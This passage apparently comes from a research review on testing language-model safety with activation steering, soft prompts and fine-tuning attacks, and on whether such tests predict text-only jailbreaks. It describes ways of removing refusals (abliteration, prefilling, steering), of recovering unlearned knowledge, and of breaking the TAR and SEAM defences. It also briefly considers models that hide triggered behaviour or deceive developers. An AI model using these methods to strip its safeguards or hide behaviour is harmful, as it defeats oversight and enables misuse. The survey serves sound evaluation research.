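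Adam Jermyn's 2022 post *Latent Adversarial Training* proposed a more direct test. An adversary called the Surgeon carries out an activation attack while the model processes an ordinary input, and training then teaches the model to behave well despite the attack. If the model contains an internal switch that turns on when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, the Surgeon can flip the switch without knowing the factors. The tester can then run the model and observe its behavior instead of having to predict it.

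Without limits, the Surgeon will beat every model. Jermyn suggested keeping it away from the last few layers, letting it change perhaps a tenth of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each change. He thought limits that were too loose would be easy to notice, since the model would always do badly.

A commenter on the post pointed out that limits can also be too tight. Suppose the switch is a single activation that has to rise by 50, and the Surgeon may change each activation by at most 5. The Surgeon must then change the earlier activations that feed the switch, and the only combination that moves the switch far enough may be one that encodes the factors, so the Surgeon would again have to solve the factoring problem. The commenter proposed limiting the total change instead. With a total of 50, the Surgeon could raise the switch by 50 or change ten activations by 5 each.

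Another commenter doubted that selective changes to the activations are any easier to find than bad inputs. Jermyn conceded that a model might in effect encrypt its computations, so that no simple switch exists. He thought this unlikely unless the model was already trying to deceive its developers, in which case he expected the method to come too late.

### The safety factor

Casper (2024), in *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, pointed out that engineers often design a structure to hold five times its maximum expected load, a margin known as the factor of safety. He proposed leaving a safety margin when testing language models too, by making small changes to their activations and weights. Che and colleagues apply this principle to closed models as well as open ones. Testers can't run future jailbreaks, but they can check whether a model withstands attacks stronger than prompts.

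Casper (2025), in *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, took the argument further. He made two observations:

- When a model has a harmful capability, fine-tuning brings it out at least as well as any other known method, even if the capability is hidden behind an unknown trigger.
- The best defences of the time withstood only a few dozen fine-tuning examples.

If the first observation holds generally, a model that resists fine-tuning will probably resist prompts too. Casper therefore proposed that resistance to brief fine-tuning could support a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use), even for a model whose weights will never be public. Given the second observation, this was a research goal, because even a good model could not yet be expected to pass such a test. He said his own earlier work on training against activation attacks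 had helped but had not solved the problem as he had hoped.

The building comparison relies on the fact that a floor that holds five tonnes will also hold one, because the larger load includes the smaller. But an attacker who edits activations may push the model in a direction that no prompt does. In that case, withstanding the edit would not guarantee that the model withstands a prompt.

### When a relaxation amounts to a proof

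Researchers who verify neural networks use relaxations that do give guarantees. They mostly work with much smaller networks than today's language models, many of them built from ReLUs. A ReLU is a function that returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a tiny network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x)

For negative x both terms are 0. For positive x the output is x − 2x = −x. The output therefore never exceeds 0.

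*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) describes how a verifier avoids trying every x by computing, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value each quantity can take. Here the inputs to the two ReLUs range from −1 to 1 and from −2 to 2. The verifier replaces each ReLU with its convex hull, the smallest triangle that contains its graph over that range. The triangle for ReLU(x) has corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). At x = 0, it allows any output from 0 to 0.5, and the triangle for ReLU(2x) allows any output from 0 to 1.

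The relaxed problem allows any values in the triangles. Its maximum is at x = 0, with 0.5 for the first term and 0 for the second, so the verifier has proved that f never exceeds 0.5. This bound is correct but loose. In the real network the first term is 0 when x = 0, so no input produces the activation 0.5.

If an output above 0.7 counts as a failure, the verifier has proved that the network is safe. If the threshold is 0.3, the verifier cannot rule out a failure, although no input causes one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general rule that a relaxation used for certification may add fake activations but must never leave out a real one. In *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017), Wong and Kolter used this kind of relaxation to detect images altered to fool a classifier. For changes within a set size, their method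 never misses such an image, but it may flag harmless ones.

The triangles contain every real activation, and a linear program finds the best solution to the relaxed problem because any local optimum is also a global one. A true upper bound needs both of these properties, and a tester running a gradient attack on a language model usually has neither.

A training method by Balunović and Vechev for image classifiers lies between the two. As *Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization* (2020) explains, the method computes a convex region at a hidden layer, consisting of all the points

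a + Ae, with every entry of e between −1 and 1

where a is the centre of the region and the matrix A sets its shape. The method then searches for adversarial examples inside this region. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) classes this as an attack on an over-approximation, meaning a region that is larger than the set of real activations but contains all of it. The search may still miss the worst point. In the activation attacks on language models described earlier, the tester instead searches within a chosen distance ε of the current activations, and choosing a distance does not show that the activations of other prompts lie within it.

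Scaling full verification to language models looks very hard. The running time of exact methods can grow exponentially with network size, according to *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), and relaxations that need less compute give looser bounds. Some of this looseness may be unavoidable. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2020) reports that Salman and colleagues found signs of an inherent gap between a network's true robustness and what linear relaxations can prove. *Veriphi* (2026) still describes scaling certified training to complex datasets as a challenge, whereas training against gradient attacks scales well but gives no formal guarantees.

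A verifier also needs an exact definition of failure. For an image classifier, a failure is a changed label. Nobody has an equally exact definition of helping with a weapon, and Christiano considered this the more serious obstacle. Researchers who want extra access in tests of language models are therefore borrowing an idea from verification, but their tests don't guarantee that a model won't fail.

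### Matching the test to the attacker

Most people who use a language model can only send it text. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, argue that a successful activation attack is therefore not evidence that those people can make the model misbehave. They object that steering researchers often show that a small change to the activations removes refusals, then treat safety training as fragile in general. They argue that steering injects control directly into the network, and compare it to a device that moves someone's arm by stimulating it from outside, without the person's own motor control.

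They support this with a proof that steering almost surely produces internal states that no prompt reproduces exactly, but they leave open how close a prompt could come. They also tested a model that had been through latent adversarial training. It withstood a simple attack that made its reply begin with "Here", but steering succeeded. A tester therefore cannot infer the result of one attack from the result of the other, although some prompts might also have succeeded.

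Mishra and colleagues want benchmarks to report the two kinds of weakness separately. Suppose a company must choose between two models for a text-only service. Under text attacks, model A answers 5% of harmful requests and model B 20%. Under steering, A answers 90% and B 60%. B would look safer on an average of the two attacks, at 40% against A's 47.5%, but it is four times as likely to answer a harmful request under text attacks, the only kind the service's users can carry out.

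False positives can also lead a developer to repair failures that no user could cause. These repairs take time and can make the model less useful. For example, in experiments by Che and colleagues, the one unlearning method that largely resisted fine-tuning left models that were often poor at basic fluency.

Whether this cost is worth bearing depends on how much harm the failure could do. Let p be the probability that some prompt can cause a failure that a tampering attack has found. Let H be the harm if a user finds that prompt, and C the cost of a repair, measured in the same units. If the repair works and users would eventually find any such prompt, the developer should make it when

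p × H > C

A repair is worthwhile once p exceeds 0.1% if the harm is 1,000 times the cost of the repair, or 50% if the harm is only twice the cost. A tester looking for knowledge of biological weapons can therefore accept many more false positives than one looking for rude jokes. But nobody has a reliable value of p for an individual failure, so people who agree about the harm may still disagree about whether the repair is worthwhile.

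Matching the test to the attacker can mean granting more access. Mishra and colleagues accept that steering is a real risk when people can download a model. Meta released both Llama 2 and Llama 3 for download, but Che and colleagues observe that its reports on them do not mention tests with tampering attacks. If a test should match the attacker's access, the tests in those reports gave the tester too little.

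### Testing several kinds of attack

Even a tester allowed to fine-tune the model can miss a simpler attack. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) examined TAR and SEAM, two defences meant to help open models' safety training survive fine-tuning. During training, TAR simulates several steps of a harmful fine-tuning attack, then adjusts the model so that it would still tend to refuse afterwards.

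SEAM tries to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model. It trains the weights so that the gradient for harmful text, g, and the gradient for ordinary text, g′, point in opposite directions. If an attacker takes a small step of size η to lower the loss on harmful text, the loss on ordinary text changes by about

−η (g · g′)

For example, if g is (1, 0) and g′ is (−0.8, 0.6), their dot product is −0.8. The step lowers the loss on harmful text by η and raises the loss on ordinary text by 0.8η. An attacker who keeps taking such steps makes the model less useful for everything else.

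This works only against an attacker who follows the gradient. Kuo and colleagues used abliteration, a weight edit that removes a refusal direction without using gradients, much as Arditi and colleagues did. They also used prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. Both attacks were already well known. With one or both of them, Kuo and colleagues got more harmful answers from models protected by either defence.

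Their explanation is that a model has usually picked up harmful knowledge before anyone trains it to refuse, so fine-tuning often only has to remove the refusals. If a defence leaves the knowledge in place, an attacker can reach it with any method that gets past the refusals. Abliteration and prefilling also need few resources, so an attacker is likely to try them before fine-tuning.

Kuo and colleagues still call fine-tuning "the most expressive class of attacks". This is compatible with their findings, because expressiveness is about which changes to the weights are possible, while a defence such as TAR or SEAM affects which changes a gradient search will find. Fine-tuning could in principle reach the same weights as abliteration, so when fine-tuning fails and abliteration works, the fine-tuning result is a false negative.

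An attacker who has the weights can also combine methods. Kuo and colleagues found that abliteration followed by prefilling did better in some settings than either method alone. Che and colleagues favour tests with extra access, but they also support using varied attacks. They found that the combinations of attacks that best predicted a model's worst result under text attacks typically came from several families.

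Testing many attacks has no natural stopping point, because each new method can be combined with existing ones. Kuo and colleagues also studied only open models. Their argument supports trying several kinds of prompt on a model that users reach through a text box, but it doesn't show whether the tester should also change the weights.

### Where the views part

Casper and Mishra's group can both be right. Casper argues that a model that passes a harder test, such as resisting fine-tuning, will probably resist prompts too. Mishra and colleagues argue that failing a harder test, such as steering, doesn't show that a model will also fail against prompts. The conflict arises in practice because existing models usually fail the harder test, and testers must then decide what that failure means for people who can only use text prompts.

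Casper's reasoning is most reliable if the stronger attack can do everything a prompt can. This is easy to show for unrestricted soft prompts of the same length, but much less obvious for a small change to one layer or a few steps of fine-tuning. Even then, the attack has to succeed in practice. Kuo and colleagues emphasize this because a tester who relies on an attack that searches badly will pass unsafe models.

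A tampering attack that gives no bound could still be useful for prediction, if models that do badly under it also tend to do badly under prompts. A tester could check this by comparing many models. Jermyn's proposal needs less, because he wanted to use the attacks in training. If training against activation attacks also protects a model from harmful prompts, developers have a reason to use them even when the attack results don't predict how models do under prompts.

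False positives are harder to confirm, because a tester can rarely show that no prompt causes a given failure. A fine-tuning attack may also have taught the model a harmful behaviour it did not have before the test.

The views also differ over which deployment to prepare for. A company that offers only a text box today may later let customers fine-tune the model, or someone may steal the weights. A test that gave testers only the access attackers had at first would then have granted too little.

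## Whether each level contains the one below it

Casper's case for testing with extra access relies on each level containing the one below it. Some of these inclusions have short proofs, but others fail if the attack has a size limit or if one change must work for every input.

### Inclusions with short proofs

An attacker who can place k free vectors in front of a request can copy any hard prompt of k tokens by using the embeddings of those tokens as the vectors. The network then receives the same matrix H⁰ as it would from the text. Everything it computes afterwards depends only on H⁰ and the weights, so the output is the same too. Every hard prompt of k tokens is therefore also a soft prompt of k vectors. The reverse is false, because each position in a hard prompt can hold only one of the 128,256 embeddings in Llama-3-8B's table.

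An embedding perturbation changes H⁰, the first state of the model's stream, so an attacker who can alter the stream anywhere can make this change directly. An attacker who can alter only layer l can still get the same next-token probabilities by running the model once on the perturbed embeddings, recording the activations at layer l, and then overwriting the normal activations with the recorded ones. This works because the layers above l take no other input. For a longer reply, the attacker has to keep overwriting the activations at layer l, since the layers below l process each new token using the unaltered activations of the earlier tokens.

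Steering adds a constant vector v to the residual stream. Many networks have biases, learned vectors that a block adds to its output whatever the input. If the last block of layer l has the bias b, replacing b with b + v adds v at every position, so steering every position is also a weight change. In a model without biases, the attacker would first have to add one to the architecture. Steering only some positions has no such simple equivalent.

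An attacker who controls the weights can also reproduce a soft prompt of k vectors. They pick k rare tokens, replace their embeddings with those vectors, and type the tokens in front of the request. This takes a hard prompt as well as a weight change, so weight attacks contain soft prompts provided that the attacker can still choose the text. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats learned prefixes as extensions of the network rather than changes to its existing weights.

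Li and Liang put part of this order in writing in 2021:

discrete prompting < embedding-only tuning < prefix-tuning

Embedding-only tuning is another name for training a soft prompt, while prefix-tuning sets the activations of the added positions freely at every layer. Any soft prompt can be converted into a prefix by running it through the network and recording its activations at each layer. These activations depend only on the current and earlier positions, so later text cannot change them and the recorded values work as a prefix for any request. A soft prompt cannot reproduce every prefix of the same length, because it has fewer free values. In Llama-3-8B, one soft vector has 4,096 numbers, while one prefix position has 131,072 across the 32 layers, and a smooth function of 4,096 numbers cannot fill a space with 131,072 dimensions.

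The difference also appeared in practice. Li and Liang trained GPT-2 to turn restaurant data into sentences and scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written text. Full prefix-tuning scored 69.7, compared with 62.2 for ten free embeddings and 61.9 for twenty. A single position inserted between the data and the answer, with its activations trained at every layer, scored 67.9. Access to every layer helped more here than extra positions, although all four scores depend on how well the training went.

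Vectors inserted after the data did slightly worse than a prefix in these tests. According to Li and Liang, this is because a prefix can influence how the model processes the data, whereas the later vectors can influence only the answer. An attack on late positions therefore does not contain an attack on early ones, even if it has access to more layers.

### A model small enough to check by hand

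Most of the exceptions already occur in a model that handles one number at a time. It has three tokens, with embeddings e = −1, 0 and 1, and it computes

h = max(0, e), then y = w · h, with w = 1.

Here h plays the part of the hidden activations, w the weights and y the output.

| Attack | Outputs y it can produce |
|---|---|
| Hard prompt | 0 and 1 |
| Free embedding | every number from 0 up |
| Offset of at most 0.5 to a token's embedding | 0 to 1.5 |
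| Free activation h | every number |
| Free weight w, on the token e = 1 | every number |
| Free weight w, on the tokens e = 0 and e = −1 | only 0 |

An attacker who can set the embedding freely can choose e = 3 and get y = 3. If they can only shift a token's embedding by up to 0.5, they can get at most y = 1.5, by starting from the token e = 1. If they have to start from the token e = 0, they can get only 0.5, which is less than the 1 they could get by typing a different token. A size limit can thus reverse the order of the levels. The same can happen in tests like those of Che and colleagues, who perturbed one fixed sentence within a limit.

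Setting h = −1 gives y = −1, which no embedding can produce because the max function never returns a negative number. Setting h = 3 on the token e = 0 gives y = 3. No change to w can match that, since w · 0 is always 0. An attacker with access to all the weights could produce y = 3 by changing the token's embedding, which is also a weight. An attacker who fine-tunes only some of the matrices may not have that option.

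The order also depends on whether the attacker can choose a new change for each input. Suppose they have to add the same number c to h for every token. The outputs for the three tokens are then c, c and 1 + c. No choice of c produces 0, 0 and 3, which the attacker gets by setting w = 3, and no choice of w produces 1, 1 and 2, which they get with c = 1. If the attacker can set h separately for each token, they can produce any three outputs. An activation attack fitted to each request can therefore do things that a single weight change cannot. But a weight change can affect different requests differently, which a constant steering vector cannot do at the layer where it acts.

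Soft prompts and embedding perturbations don't have a fixed order either, because soft prompts add positions to the input while perturbations change existing ones. They coincide only if the attacker adds arbitrary tokens and then perturbs just those, with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

### Any state has an input, if the input may be any vectors

In the toy model, some activations have no matching embedding because the max function discards negative values. Transformers keep more of their input because each block adds its output to the stream instead of replacing it. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) uses this to prove that a standard transformer is surjective, meaning that every possible output has an input that produces it. These inputs and outputs are sequences of vectors, not text.

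Their proof assumes only that a block is continuous and that it normalises the stream before reading it, as blocks in most current language models do. Normalisation rescales the vectors to a bounded length, so what the block adds to the stream is bounded too. Suppose the stream were a single number, a block could add anything between −2 and 2, and the target output were 10. An input of 8 would give at most 10, and an input of 12 would give at least 10. Because the output changes continuously with the input, some input from 8 to 12 would give exactly 10.

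For vectors, Jiang and Haghtalab replace this last step with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. A block turns x into x + f(LN(x)), where LN is the normalisation and f the rest of the block. To produce a target y, they look for an x that satisfies

x = y − f(LN(x)).

If the length of f(LN(x)) never exceeds M, the right-hand side maps every point in a ball of radius M + ‖y‖ + 1 back into that ball. By Brouwer's theorem, a continuous function that does this maps at least one point to itself, and that point is the required x. The argument also works for whole sequences and for other bounded normalisations, including the RMSNorm used in Llama models. Since each block can produce any output, a stack of blocks can too.

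Applied to the layers up to l, the theorem implies that for any activations an attacker could write at layer l, some set of embeddings produces them. For the next token, an unlimited change to all embeddings is therefore as powerful as an unlimited change at one inner layer. This holds only if the attacker can change the embedding at every position. A soft prompt of 20 vectors before the seven-token question has 81,920 free numbers, but the activations at one layer for all 27 positions consist of 110,592 numbers, so the soft prompt can produce only a small fraction of the possible activations. The result also does not extend to attacks that set several layers independently, such as prefix-tuning.

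Jiang and Haghtalab tested their construction on GPT-2, using 20 sentences from *New York Times* articles published in 2025, after GPT-2 was trained, and 25 strings of random words. They worked through each text from left to right, using 200 steps of gradient descent per position to find an input vector that produced the desired output. This worked for all 45 texts and took about ten seconds per token. Each output position had its own input vector, so the model was not generating a continuation on its own.

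The authors acknowledge that the result doesn't apply directly to attacks through text, where inputs are tokens and the model's output becomes its next input. They also prove that most pairs of successive outputs are impossible in a simplified form of generation, where the output vector at one step is used directly as the next input. The blocks can add only a bounded amount to the stream, so the second output must lie within a fixed distance of the first.

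Surjectivity does not make the input for a given output easy to find, and it does not depend on what the model has learned. Jiang and Haghtalab note that even the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, is surjective. An attacker may need to know a harmful text already to obtain it this way. The attacker could still force a short opening such as "Sure, the answer is" and let the model generate the rest, as existing jailbreaks do. Jiang and Haghtalab take surjectivity as further evidence that safety training alone is not a sufficient defence. But the theorem holds for both a carefully trained model and one with random weights, so it does not help a tester distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one.

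### No prompt matches a steered state exactly

When the input must be text, the relevant results build on *injectivity*, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different activations at their last token, that is, with probability one over the random initial weights.

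Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between the activations of two prompts as a function of the weights. If there were only one weight θ and the function were (θ − 1)², the activations would coincide only at θ = 1, and a weight drawn from a continuous range has probability zero of being exactly 1. In a real transformer the function is far more complicated but still real-analytic, meaning that it equals a power series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. They rule out the first case by constructing, for any two prompts, weights that give them different activations. They then show that the probability of the activations coinciding remains zero after a finite number of ordinary gradient steps.

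They also compared about five billion pairs of real prompts on each of several models and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last. Someone can still build a model with collisions, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding. The proof also treats weights as real numbers, whereas computers round them, but tests on models with heavily rounded weights found no collisions either.

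Because activations identify the prompt, one can recover the prompt from them. SipIt, an algorithm from the same paper, tries tokens at the first position until one gives the observed activation, fixes that token, and moves to the next position. It needs at most one trial per vocabulary entry at each position. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average.

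Mishra and colleagues extend the proof to steering. Let r̃ᵢ be the steered activation at position i of one prompt, and r′ₖ the normal activation at position k of any other prompt. They prove that the two almost surely differ in three situations:

- The weights and the steering vector v are both random (Theorem 4.2).
- The vector v is the difference between the average activations of two groups of prompts, as in most steering research (Theorem 4.4).
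- An attacker has chosen v so that r̃ᵢ = r′ₖ. The steered and normal activations then almost surely differ at the next position (Theorem 4.5).

The toy model illustrates the first theorem. Its tokens produce only h = 0 and h = 1, and adding a random number to either has zero probability of giving exactly 0 or 1. A real model has far more possible prompts, but a fixed-length context window still limits them to a finite number, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space.

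Theorem 4.4 needs a separate proof because v now depends on the same weights as the activations. The theorem also requires at least two prompts in each group. With a single prompt x in one group and y in the other, v would be the activation of x minus that of y. Adding v to the activation of y would then give the activation of x, so the prompt x would produce the steered state at that position. The proof also assumes that the prompts in the groups vary in length and wording, which is true of realistic groups. All three theorems concern adding a vector. They don't directly cover removing a direction, as Arditi and colleagues did, although a similar argument may work.

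These theorems are consistent with Jiang and Haghtalab's proof that every state has an input, because the results allow different inputs. A steered state at one layer has a matching set of embeddings, but almost surely none that consists of token embeddings. Similarly, the equation x³ = 10 has a solution if x can be any real number, but not if x has to be a whole number.

### Searching for prompts that imitate steering

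Mishra and colleagues looked for matching prompts in three small chat models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They used two kinds of steering, one that suppresses refusals and one that gives the model an "evil" persona, with ten test prompts for each. SipIt recovered the prompts from normal activations, but it failed at the first token every time with steered activations.

They then took the nearest token at each position instead of requiring a match. This usually returned the original prompt, to which the model responded without the steered behaviour. Steering had moved the activations away from those of the original prompt, but not towards those of any other prompt that the search considered. SipIt builds a prompt of the same length one token at a time, so it could not find a longer prompt or one with a different structure.

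To test longer prompts, the researchers put up to 64 examples of harmful questions with compliant answers before the request. With 32 or 64 examples, the Llama model often stopped refusing, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. In the other two models, the distance rose only a little. An automatic prompt optimiser and soft prompts of 1 to 15 vectors also failed to reproduce the steered replies. The theorems do not cover soft prompts, so their failure might only reflect a poor search or too few vectors.

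### What an exact mismatch does not rule out

Mishra and colleagues conclude from the theorems that no prompt produces the steered model's behaviour. This is correct if "behaviour" means the exact internal states, but a tester usually cares about the output text. The prompts "How do I pick a lock?" and "How can I pick a lock?" almost surely produce different activations, by the result of Nikolaou and colleagues, but this does not imply that a model which answers the first must refuse the second.

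Theorem 4.2 also applies to steering vectors too short to affect the output. If the random vector had a length of about one millionth, the steered state would still almost surely match no prompt, but the model's replies would normally stay the same. The lack of an exact match therefore doesn't limit how similar the behaviour can be.

The theorems don't address the more important question of whether some prompt produces activations close enough to the steered ones to give the same output. Suppose the most likely next token under steering scores 2 points above any other, and replacing the steered activations with those of a nearby prompt changes each score by at most 0.5. That token still leads by at least 1 point, so a system that always picks the most likely token will pick the same one.

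A prompt may not need to produce anything close to the steered activations to have the same effect. When the Llama model stopped refusing after many examples, its activations were far from the steered ones. The researchers also showed the model a steered reply and told it to copy the text. It copied the reply word for word, but its activations still differed. Copying gives an attacker nothing new, but it shows that the same text can come from different activations. On Llama-3-8B, forcing replies to open with "Here" raised the share of harmful requests the model did not refuse from 4% to 93%, compared with 99% for steering. An attacker needs some control over the reply to do this, but not over the activations.

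The search results support Mishra and colleagues' position better than the theorems do. The models refused the harmful requests even with the nearest prompts the searches found. Had they complied, steering would have looked like a good guide to what prompts can do. But the searches covered only a few dozen prompts on small models, so a working prompt may still exist.

### What a weight change can do that a prompt cannot

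The inclusions so far run upwards, from prompts to weights. A hard prompt is limited first by how little information it carries, which is about 339 bits for a 20-token prompt to Llama-3-8B. Specifying a pattern of answers to 400 yes-or-no questions takes 400 bits, so if the model always gives its most likely answer, prompts of that length cannot make it produce every possible pattern.

In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that for some sets of questions, no transformer with fixed weights can learn every possible set of answers from hard prompts whose length grows only polynomially with the length of the answers. They also show that deciding whether a suitable prompt exists is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer, so no known method solves the problem quickly in every case. That proof uses specially constructed transformers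 that encode logic puzzles, so it does not establish that finding a jailbreak for a particular chat model is hard.

Adding more vectors to a soft prompt does not remove all of its limits. For a given single-layer transformer, *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs two examples that no soft prompt can make the model memorise, under mild assumptions. The examples share a token, and the outputs at that token are too closely related for a prompt to set them independently. Fine-tuning can change this relation. Other researchers have proved that soft prompts can make a transformer memorise any finite dataset, but they could construct a suitable transformer, whereas an attacker must use the target model as it is.

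The reason lies partly in how attention works. At each position, an attention block takes a weighted average of information from the positions it can read, with weights that add up to 1. *Rethinking Efficient Tuning Methods from a Unified Perspective* (2023) writes the effect of a prefix as

new output = (1 − λ) · original output + λ · output from the prefix

where λ is the share of attention that goes to the prefix. Suppose a position gives 60% of its attention to "lock", 30% to "pick" and 10% to the rest. A prefix that takes half the attention reduces these shares to 30%, 15% and 5%. "Lock" still gets twice as much as "pick". An attacker who changes the weights that compute attention can reverse that ratio within the layer, which the prefix cannot do.

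Petrov, Torr and Bibi argued from this in 2023 that a prefix can only bias the output of an attention layer and cannot change how the layer distributes attention over the text. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes that this is why prefixes perform badly. It reports experiments in which prefixes changed attention patterns considerably, especially when they were long relative to the input, and still performed poorly. The two findings can both hold, because the formula fixes the ratios only for a layer whose input from the text is unchanged. Once a prefix has altered the output of one layer, the next layer computes its attention from different vectors, so the limit is weaker for a model with 32 layers than for a single layer.

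Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, found a case where weight changes succeeded and soft prompts did not. They trained small networks to predict coin flips. Each training sequence came from a coin with a random bias, so the networks had to estimate the bias from the flips so far. The best possible prediction in this setting is

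probability of heads = (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2).

The researchers then tried to adapt the networks to a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. Six trained soft vectors made the predictions optimal. The researchers also tried all 64 possible hard prefixes of six flips, and none did as well. The soft vectors put the network into internal states that no hard prefix of that length produced.

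In the second task, half the sequences came from a coin with a 20% chance of heads and half from one with an 80% chance. No hard or soft prefix reached the optimum, and lengthening the soft prefix from 6 to 25 vectors did not help. Full fine-tuning and LoRA on the transformer both reached the optimum.

In the two-coin task, the correct probability of heads is 68% after one head and 80% after ten, because by then the coin is almost certainly the second one. The original predictor gives 67% and 92%. Its second figure is too high because it allows for coins with a bias above 80%. Adding a prefix of three heads and three tails lowers that figure to 78%, but also lowers the first to 56%. Flips can only move the predictor's estimate towards one bias or make it more or less certain, while the task requires an estimate restricted to exactly two biases.

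This explanation applies only to an ideal predictor with hard prefixes. Soft vectors are unlike anything in the training data, so they could in principle have overcome the limit, and tuning might have missed a prefix that works. The networks were also tiny, and the transformer had a single attention layer. Genewein and colleagues also trained soft prompts for a transformer whose weights were still random. With the right vectors, it predicted flips from random coins almost optimally for the 50 flips used in tuning, then quickly got worse. A soft prompt can therefore do more than bring out what a model learned in training, even though soft prompts failed to make a well-trained predictor optimal for two coins.

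## Whether attacks with more access succeed more often

Containment concerns what a perfect search could find, and real searches can do worse with more access than with less. The false negatives that result have three main causes:

- The optimiser may be poor. It can get stuck, or it can lower a loss that does not track harmful answers closely.
- The budget may be too small, whether in steps, training examples or attempts.
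- A defence may hinder gradients without removing the harmful behaviour, so that attacks without gradients still work.

A tester can often find out why a gradient attack falls behind by changing one thing at a time. If longer runs or more attempts raise the success rate, the original runs were too short or too few. If another method does better with the same compute even on an undefended model, the optimiser is probably the problem. If gradient attacks fall behind only on the defended model, the defence is probably making the gradients less useful.

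### Soft prompts and fine-tuning on Llama 2

Schwinn and colleagues compared a universal soft prompt with fine-tuning on Llama 2. They optimised the soft prompt on 130 harmful requests, a quarter of their set, and tested both attacks on the rest. Fine-tuning for 50 iterations succeeded on 88.8% of the test requests. The soft prompt matched that rate after 30 iterations and reached 93.6% after 90, and it used less memory.

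An attacker with full control of the weights can reproduce any soft prompt by overwriting the embeddings of rare tokens, so some weight attack must match or beat the soft prompt's 93.6% success rate. The fine-tuning run did not reach that rate. It used QLoRA, a memory-saving form of LoRA that normally leaves the embedding table unchanged, so it may not have been able to copy the soft prompt exactly.

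The comparison also favoured the soft prompt in other ways. The soft prompt was trained on requests from the same set as the test requests, whereas the fine-tuning data came from a separate collection published by Anthropic. The highest soft-prompt figure came after 90 iterations, compared with 50 for fine-tuning. The test also counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, however useless. The result is good evidence that soft prompts take little compute, but it only weakly supports the claim that they beat a well-tuned fine-tuning attack.

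### More vectors, fewer answers

Giving the optimiser more numbers to set can make an attack less successful. Schwinn and colleagues showed this on a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Schwinn's group wrote 55 questions about the books. The ordinary model answered 19 correctly (34.5%), and the unlearned model answered 2 (3.6%). The table gives the share of questions that the unlearned model answered correctly at least once under attack.

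| Attack | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate soft prompt for each question | 20.0% | 16.4% | 14.5% |
| One universal soft prompt | 25.5% | 25.5% | 16.4% |

The universal attack did better in every column, even though it is more restricted than the separate attacks. As with GCG's suffixes, each separate search could have found the universal attack, so the separate searches produced false negatives. Comparisons between columns are less exact, because the possible 20-vector attacks don't strictly include the one-vector attacks. The other 19 vectors still take up positions and receive some attention.

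Schwinn and colleagues attribute both patterns to overfitting. The attack's target was an affirmative opening without the answer, since including the answer would have supplied it to the model, so the loss measured only how probable the opening was. With 81,920 numbers to set instead of 4,096, the optimiser has many more ways to force the opening, and some of them may disrupt whatever information about the question remains in the model. The loss falls, but the text after "the answer is" gets worse. A universal soft prompt has to work for many questions, which rules out some of these shortcuts.

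More steps would not necessarily help, because the problem is what the search optimises. However, the drop from 25.5% to 16.4% is a difference of only five questions. On a second unlearning test, about invented authors, the number of vectors made little difference.

A much simpler attack did better than any in the table. Schwinn and colleagues asked the unlearned model each question 100 times without changing the input, and raised the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random. The correct answer appeared at least once for 27.8% of the questions. The best soft prompts did better, at 30.9%, only when the researchers also read answers from the model's intermediate layers. An attacker who can only enter text and set the temperature can therefore recover more than one who optimises embeddings badly.

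### Defences that make fine-tuning harder

Kuo and colleagues attacked two defences against fine-tuning, TAR and SEAM. TAR trains the model against simulated attacks and uses a second loss to keep the model's ordinary answers and hidden activations close to the original's. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR and described it as the first method to withstand the kind of red-teaming used in the paper.

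SEAM combines its opposed gradients with a loss that makes harmful replies less probable from the start. An attacker then needs more steps to make harmful replies likely again, and each step does more damage to the model's other abilities. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) calls this a "no-win situation" because a weak attack leaves the model harmless and a strong one ruins it. The paper's threat model covers only fine-tuning, including LoRA.

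Testing such a defence is difficult because fine-tuning has many settings. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested TAR and RepNoise, an earlier defence that pushes the activations of harmful text towards random noise. RepNoise's original tests used the training examples in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran the same attack five times. At two of the learning rates, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

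Qi and colleagues tested a TAR model that its developers had trained to lose knowledge relevant to biological weapons. It scored about 25% on a four-choice test of that knowledge, the same as guessing. They repeated three attacks from the original tests, in which two had not raised the score and the third had raised it to about 45%. When they ran each attack with five random seeds, all three raised the score above 60% at least once, close to the model's score before TAR.

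Averages can hide such failures. The original TAR paper reported a mean over 28 attacks, mostly fine-tuning with different settings. Only two of them used LoRA, which largely broke TAR. If 26 attacks left a model's score at 25% and two raised it to 65%, the mean would be about 28%. An attacker free to choose would use one of those two.

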